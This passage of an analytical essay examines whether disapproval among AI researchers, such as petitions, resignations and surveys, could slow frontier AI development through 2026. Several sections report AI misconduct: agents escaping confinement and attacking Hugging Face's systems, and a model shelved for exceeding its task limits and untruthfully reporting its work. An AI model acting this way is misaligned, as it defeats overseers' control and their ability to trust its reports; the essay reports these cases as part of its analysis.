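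The median and the mean fall on either side of the 8% threshold in Grace's arms-race game, so a government that accepted the median would race, while one that accepted the mean would hold back as long as its rival did. About 35% of the researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38% said faster progress would.

### Refusals that cost nothing

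AI researchers object much more strongly to some military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those contacted. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly, if their own organization decided to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

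So a large part of the field disapproved of one narrow use of AI. The survey doesn't show that the same people would refuse to make AI more capable in general. But 59% supported prepublication review of research that had some chance of causing harm, which suggests they would accept some limits on their own work.

Saying that one would resign is easier than resigning. Only about a dozen people resigned from Google over Project Maven, fewer than one in 5,000 employees. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, most of Google's staff weren't AI researchers, and the company backed down before many people had to decide. Still, I expect far fewer than 31% would actually leave a well-paid job, especially if they could transfer to another project.

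People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the survey. Their final sample contains about 4% of those invited. Suppose 40% of respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. If opponents were twice as likely as everyone else to complete the survey, the true share among those invited would be 25%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 57%.

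Before a public event at Harvard on the risk of extinction from AI, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at about 50% on average, roughly three times the mean in Grace's survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to a change in the question's wording and advances in AI between the two surveys.

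Surveys also tend to miss people at frontier AI companies, whose refusal would matter most, because researchers usually find participants through published papers and these companies publish less than universities do. About 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Respondents at firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, so opinions may have changed a lot since.

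### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A norm depends on what people believe about each other, but surveys of AI researchers mostly collect their own opinions. A 2022 survey of specialists in natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) is a partial exception, because its organizers also asked people to predict how their colleagues would answer. IFLScience reports that 58% of respondents agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field.

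Some of the predictions were badly wrong. Only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. Researchers can misjudge one another's views even on a subject they discuss constantly. But this was a technical question, and they may be better or worse at guessing which kinds of work their colleagues consider wrong to do.

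Clark and colleagues found that psychology professors rated their risk of being ostracized for sharing their opinions at 55 out of 100 on average. But their average support for ostracizing someone was only 15, even when that person had proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for racial or gender differences, which is among the most taboo conclusions. The professors also felt contempt for colleagues who campaigned to retract papers on moral grounds.

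These two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the professors were mistaken. A few hostile colleagues can make someone's life miserable, and if one in 20 professors would ostracize a colleague for an opinion, someone in a department of 40 could expect about two to do so. But the result fits Kuran's idea that a rule can seem to have much more support than it does. A small, vocal group might be enough to make capabilities research feel disreputable.

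In the main recent surveys of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues, Field and AAAI report what researchers think about AI. They don't report how many colleagues researchers expect to turn down capabilities work, how many they think would disapprove of doing it, or whether they would turn it down themselves if most others did. Without those answers, we can't tell whether many researchers would stop if others stopped, or hardly any. We also can't predict whether publishing researchers' opinions would embolden critics of rapid development, as accurate figures emboldened the Saudi husbands, or discourage them.

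### The public is more worried

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so these figures are more representative than those from a survey of researchers who chose to reply to an email.

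British people also see more danger in AI than researchers do. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share among researchers in their own survey. Friends and relatives may therefore be more likely than lab colleagues to put pressure on a capabilities researcher. But someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly may still be proud of a daughter who works at OpenAI. To measure stigma, pollsters would have to ask what people think of capabilities researchers.

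## Disapproval within AI research up to the end of 2026

Colleagues can penalise a capabilities researcher in ways that relatives usually can't, by refusing to hire them, share data with them or write them a reference. University researchers have little of that power over the people who train the most capable models. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% the year before. The index also shows that the share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who took jobs in industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share who took jobs in academia fell from about 42% to 20%.

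Academics still write more of the most cited papers than companies do, and they teach nearly everyone who later joins a company. Their disapproval is therefore most likely to matter before students take their first jobs.

AI companies compete for the best researchers with more than salaries. Curi reports that top researchers get favourable terms on their shares and can criticize their employers and rivals in public. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. Because these researchers are scarce, they give up a lot of money if they quit, but they also have unusual influence when they threaten to.

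### Norms about publishing

In 2020, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, told authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including any harm it might do. Authors could write that this didn't apply if their paper was purely theoretical, and referees could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. A year later, the organizers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks whether the authors have discussed possible harms.

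Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues at Northwestern University read 300 of the 2020 statements and found that authors varied widely in how specific they were about the consequences. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers. These studies show what researchers wrote, but not whether anyone dropped a project. It seems unlikely that many did, since most authors wrote the statement after finishing the research, when they had good reason to publish it.

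From 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI required researchers seeking funding to satisfy a panel that they had considered the risks to society. Of those who answered a survey after the first year, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project. This was a formal condition of funding rather than a social norm, and its effect on how people did their research is clearer than any effect on whether they did it.

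During the argument over the NeurIPS rule, Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular system for recognizing objects in video, said he had given up computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers released YOLOv4, a faster and more accurate version. They could continue without his help because he had published the method and the code.

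Researchers have also tried to stop particular papers. In 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers could predict whether someone was likely to be a criminal from a photograph of their face, and that the publisher Springer would publish the work. More than 2,400 people signed a letter asking Springer to withdraw it and all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer replied that it had rejected the paper after peer review, so the letter may have had no effect on that paper, but anyone planning a similar one could now see how colleagues would react.

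The machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher met a similar reaction in June 2022. He had trained a language model, known as GPT-4chan, on more than three years of posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, then let it post there thousands of times without telling users that it was a machine. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, blocked downloads of it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford wrote a public condemnation that more than 300 people signed. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, but objected to how Kilcher had used his model. They admitted that the field had no shared norms about releasing language models.

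Kilcher doesn't seem to have faced lasting stigma from the condemnation. Within a year, he was helping to lead OpenAssistant, a project in which thousands of volunteers built an open alternative to ChatGPT.

Criminal prediction and GPT-4chan were easy to condemn because most AI researchers had no stake in them and could see who might get hurt. Neither protest was against making AI more capable. A norm about publishing would also do little to slow the companies, because researchers can stop publishing and keep working as fast as before, as with fission in 1940. The companies already keep much of their research secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

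### A petition from inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July, 1,171 people had signed it, and Nolan put the total at more than 1,300 by September. Euronews presented the statement as a response to the attack in *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026).

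The signers wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, to refuse a project or to quit.

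If Scher and colleagues were right that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, the number of July signers equaled nearly a quarter of that total. The true share is probably lower, because the companies have grown and some signers may not be technical. The number is still large for an industry in which a few dozen signatures used to make news.

This differs from the roughly 25% that tipped Centola's groups into using a new name, because Centola's confederates used the new name in every round, whereas the signers went on doing their usual jobs. The signers included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so their employees took little risk by signing too.

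The petition is better evidence of what AI researchers expect of one another, which the big surveys left out. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement helps to "establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In Bicchieri's terms, many signers may already prefer to slow down if others do. But the statement didn't commit them to slowing down even if others did, and people could sign it while hoping nobody would ever use the tools.

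### Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

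Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern rises with seniority. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to carry on.

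Earlier resignations with similar warnings had attracted far less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives several reasons why this one spread. The attack on Hugging Face and a famous mathematical result from OpenAI had already made people outside the industry take AI more seriously. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, guesses that Coxon had also asked safety campaigners to share the post. A former OpenAI researcher happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the story to spread so far.

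Miller had predicted in 2023 that journalists would provoke outrage about AI because it sells, and Lambert thinks fear was the simplest story to tell. The coverage could strengthen one of the two beliefs that support a norm and weaken the other. Readers learned that people inside the companies thought the work might kill everyone, which makes it look less respectable, but also that nearly all of those people were staying. Some critics personally attacked Coxon, who had left, making Coxon the first person to suffer for breaking ranks.

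Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, with less publicity, and explained his reasons after Coxon's announcement. Benton describes safety researchers as feeling trapped, because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they may take part in something terrible if they continue. He would be content if AI kept improving at its present rate instead of accelerating.

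Benton also points out two obstacles to collective restraint. Companies that agreed to hold back could currently face antitrust cases. Outsiders also can't see the most advanced work, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Secrecy would weaken an informal norm as much as a formal agreement. Benton hopes to make the work more visible in his new job at METR, the independent evaluator.

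### Company leaders call for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. White describes his plan in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Companies would give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, firms in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards, and governments would eventually reach international agreements.

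Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, Elon Musk said Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the general direction but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluation but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. The leaders publicly agreed that a slower pace would be good, but the only thing they promised immediately was access for outside evaluators. White also notes that Anthropic had decided not to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

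The American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, rejected a slowdown. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American warnings fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. Amodei had probably made China less likely to respond favorably by writing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

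Grace had suggested that if only fear of China kept America from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown. In September 2026, neither government seemed interested. The head of China's state security ministry did warn that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks, which was a small sign of common ground. But he wanted stronger protection against those threats, which a country can pursue without slowing its research. Chinese researchers may also think differently from officials.

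At the end of September, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to regulate themselves on safety. Trump called it "morally binding". The pledge covered safeguards and did not address the speed of capabilities research.

### An appeal to leave, without blame

In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio went further than the July petition by asking people to leave. He addressed the letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. But he wrote that he did not mean "to pass judgement" on anyone who stayed, and accepted that there were real reasons to stay. He was appealing to conscience and did not try to create a stigma, since someone who ignored him had no reason to fear losing his respect.

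Bengio's account of his career suggests why he chose this approach. For years, he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come. Harsher criticism might have made him even more defensive, though it might also have made him listen sooner.

Bengio offered his readers somewhere else to work: LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. The biologists who renounced mirror life also had acceptable work to move to, which probably made renouncing it easier. But the offer also meant that Bengio was recruiting for his own organization. And because he asked those who put safety first to leave, his success would bring about the adverse selection that Alexander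 feared, unless enough of the people who stayed found the companies harder to run without those who had left.

### Students and universities

American students were showing hostility to AI before the July petition. In May 2026, graduates of the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he spoke about AI's promise. An audience at the University of Central Florida objected when a property executive called AI the next industrial revolution. At Middle Tennessee State University, the head of a record company told jeering graduates to accept AI because it was only a tool. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, barely mentioned AI when he spoke at Stanford on 14 June. Dozens of students walked out, some of them protesting about Google's alleged help with immigration surveillance.

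These incidents come from a Korean report on American campuses, 설 (2026), in *취업도 안 되는데 AI 자랑하냐"⋯美 대학가 뒤덮은 '반 AI' 정서*. It attributes the anger mostly to worry about jobs. In one poll, 42% of the youngest adults expected AI to harm their job prospects and pay, compared with 33% of the next generation up. Worry about jobs is a weak basis for a norm against capabilities research, because a computer science student who fears not finding work may be more eager to join a company that is hiring. In Florida, the objections came mainly from arts and humanities graduates, few of whom would have built AI.

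Some appeals to researchers themselves are milder. In November, a columnist for the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), urged laboratories with corporate partners to think about the consequences of their work. Her column, *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), mentions a $125 million semiconductor centre that the university opened with Meta and several chip companies, but she didn't ask anyone to give up the money. A doctoral student who had founded a machine-learning group at UCLA told her that if OpenAI didn't build the next chatbot, "somebody else will". Coxon had heard the same answer at Anthropic. One column can't show what students in general think.

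Some scholars have turned down jobs at AI companies for reasons that have little to do with disapproval. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar of Stanford worry that universities are losing the people who understand AI well enough to help govern it. They describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts for the companies. If many academics shared their view, fewer could end up moving to the companies, even if none of them thought capabilities research was wrong. But the departures they describe suggest that academics were still mostly drawn to the companies.

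### What employees changed

Researchers had more visible success in changing their companies' politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticized it. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Someone close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

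It is unclear how much of this was due to the employees. OpenAI said its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources add that executives were also responding to public anger and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Still, a company that can barely replace its best researchers probably took some notice of them. Workers' refusals to do military work, which began at Google over Project Maven, had already shown that staff can change what their employer does, even if they don't change what the industry does.

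All of these changes concerned donations, laws and contracts, and none stopped a project to make models more capable. A company can support an audit bill without losing much time to competitors, so executives may find this the easiest way to satisfy worried employees.

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, whom it accused of breaking its procedures for handling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes them as members of the safety team. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all three had been posting about AI's dangers. Three weeks before the announcement, one of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what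 OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The public evidence doesn't show whether their opinions played any part. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and other outspoken employees kept their jobs. But colleagues can't easily tell either, and some may say less as a result. The case also shows how hard it is for employees to make company research visible to outsiders, since one who tells an independent evaluator too much can be fired. An evaluator with official access, of the kind Altman had promised, would not depend on such disclosures.

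### The model that OpenAI scrapped

On 28 September, a few days before the dismissals, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled a major release, a model called GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. If employees had forced the decision, it would be the best example so far of disapproval holding back a more capable system.

The available evidence suggests instead that OpenAI shelved the model because of test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its task and at truthfully reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). She told reporters that it would also go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and "avoiding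 laziness" when a task becomes difficult (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing, which is the closest thing to evidence of staff pressure. Finding such problems was their job, and no report describes a petition or a threat to resign over this model. Employees may have contributed indirectly by making it harder for managers to ignore a bad result. The government, which was investigating the company's safety practices, or customers, who don't want an agent that lies about its work, may have had the same effect.

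Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a decision that would drive away customers, some of whom were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same underlying model. It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after confirming the cancellation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The decision therefore kept a badly behaved model from the public but delayed the next Astra by only weeks.

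The pauses in training that summer are somewhat better evidence that staff had influence. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, partly in response to growing concern, including the July petition. In late September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that used outside tools. But between those pauses, on 28 August, it began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

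### Whether the research slowed down

AI companies' model releases showed no sign of slowing by the end of 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counts three new OpenAI models in September alone, before the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol. In November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

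Anthropic's internal data suggests that progress sped up. In November, METR published an analysis of this data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

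Disapproval may still have had an effect. The models that METR assessed came largely from work done before Coxon resigned, and progress might have been even faster without the pauses. In the rough model used earlier, with an exponent of 0.4, losing 2% of researchers without replacement slows progress by less than 1%, which nobody could detect beside a doubling. Even so, the protests of 2026 had not come close to offsetting the forces speeding up progress.

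The growing use of AI in research also changes what a refusal can achieve. Frazier reports that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If a day of work by an agent were worth as much as a day by a person, agents would do about 76% of the work. This is close to the 80% assumed in the earlier example, so the results are similar. Losing 10% of the researchers would slow progress by about 1% if colleagues could take over their agents, and by about 4% if nobody could.

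The truth is probably between the two. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. However, Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt. While that remains true, each researcher who leaves takes away more than one person's work, at least until someone else learns to direct the agents. If AI no longer needs this help, researchers will lose the influence that their scarcity gives them. A norm that depends on people refusing to do the work would then come too late, so its supporters have a reason to establish it soon.

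### The case for staying

The usual argument for staying at a frontier AI company is that somebody worse would take the job. This argument is strongest for people who can stop something. The employees who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had access to the model before its release, and managers acted on what they found. Company researchers also work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, so a safety researcher who leaves may be left studying outdated problems.

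By staying at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks also made Coxon's warning more powerful. Newspapers had reported dramatic resignations before, but this one carried unusual weight because two current employees agreed with him despite having a lot to lose. If everyone who shared his fears had left in 2024, the companies could have dismissed them all as outsiders who no longer knew what was happening.

The argument is weaker for someone who trains models. Their work directly speeds up the race, and they can't point to a dangerous release that they might prevent. Even if a company replaces them quickly, it may have to pay more or hire someone less able. A careful capabilities researcher may have some influence over colleagues, but Coxon had three years to see how much difference this made and decided it wasn't enough.

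People who stay also have a strong incentive to overestimate their influence, since the belief lets them keep a fascinating job and valuable shares. They could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a manager overruling a failed safety test, and telling a few colleagues, who could then hold them to it. If enough people did this, each would also know how many others were prepared to leave.
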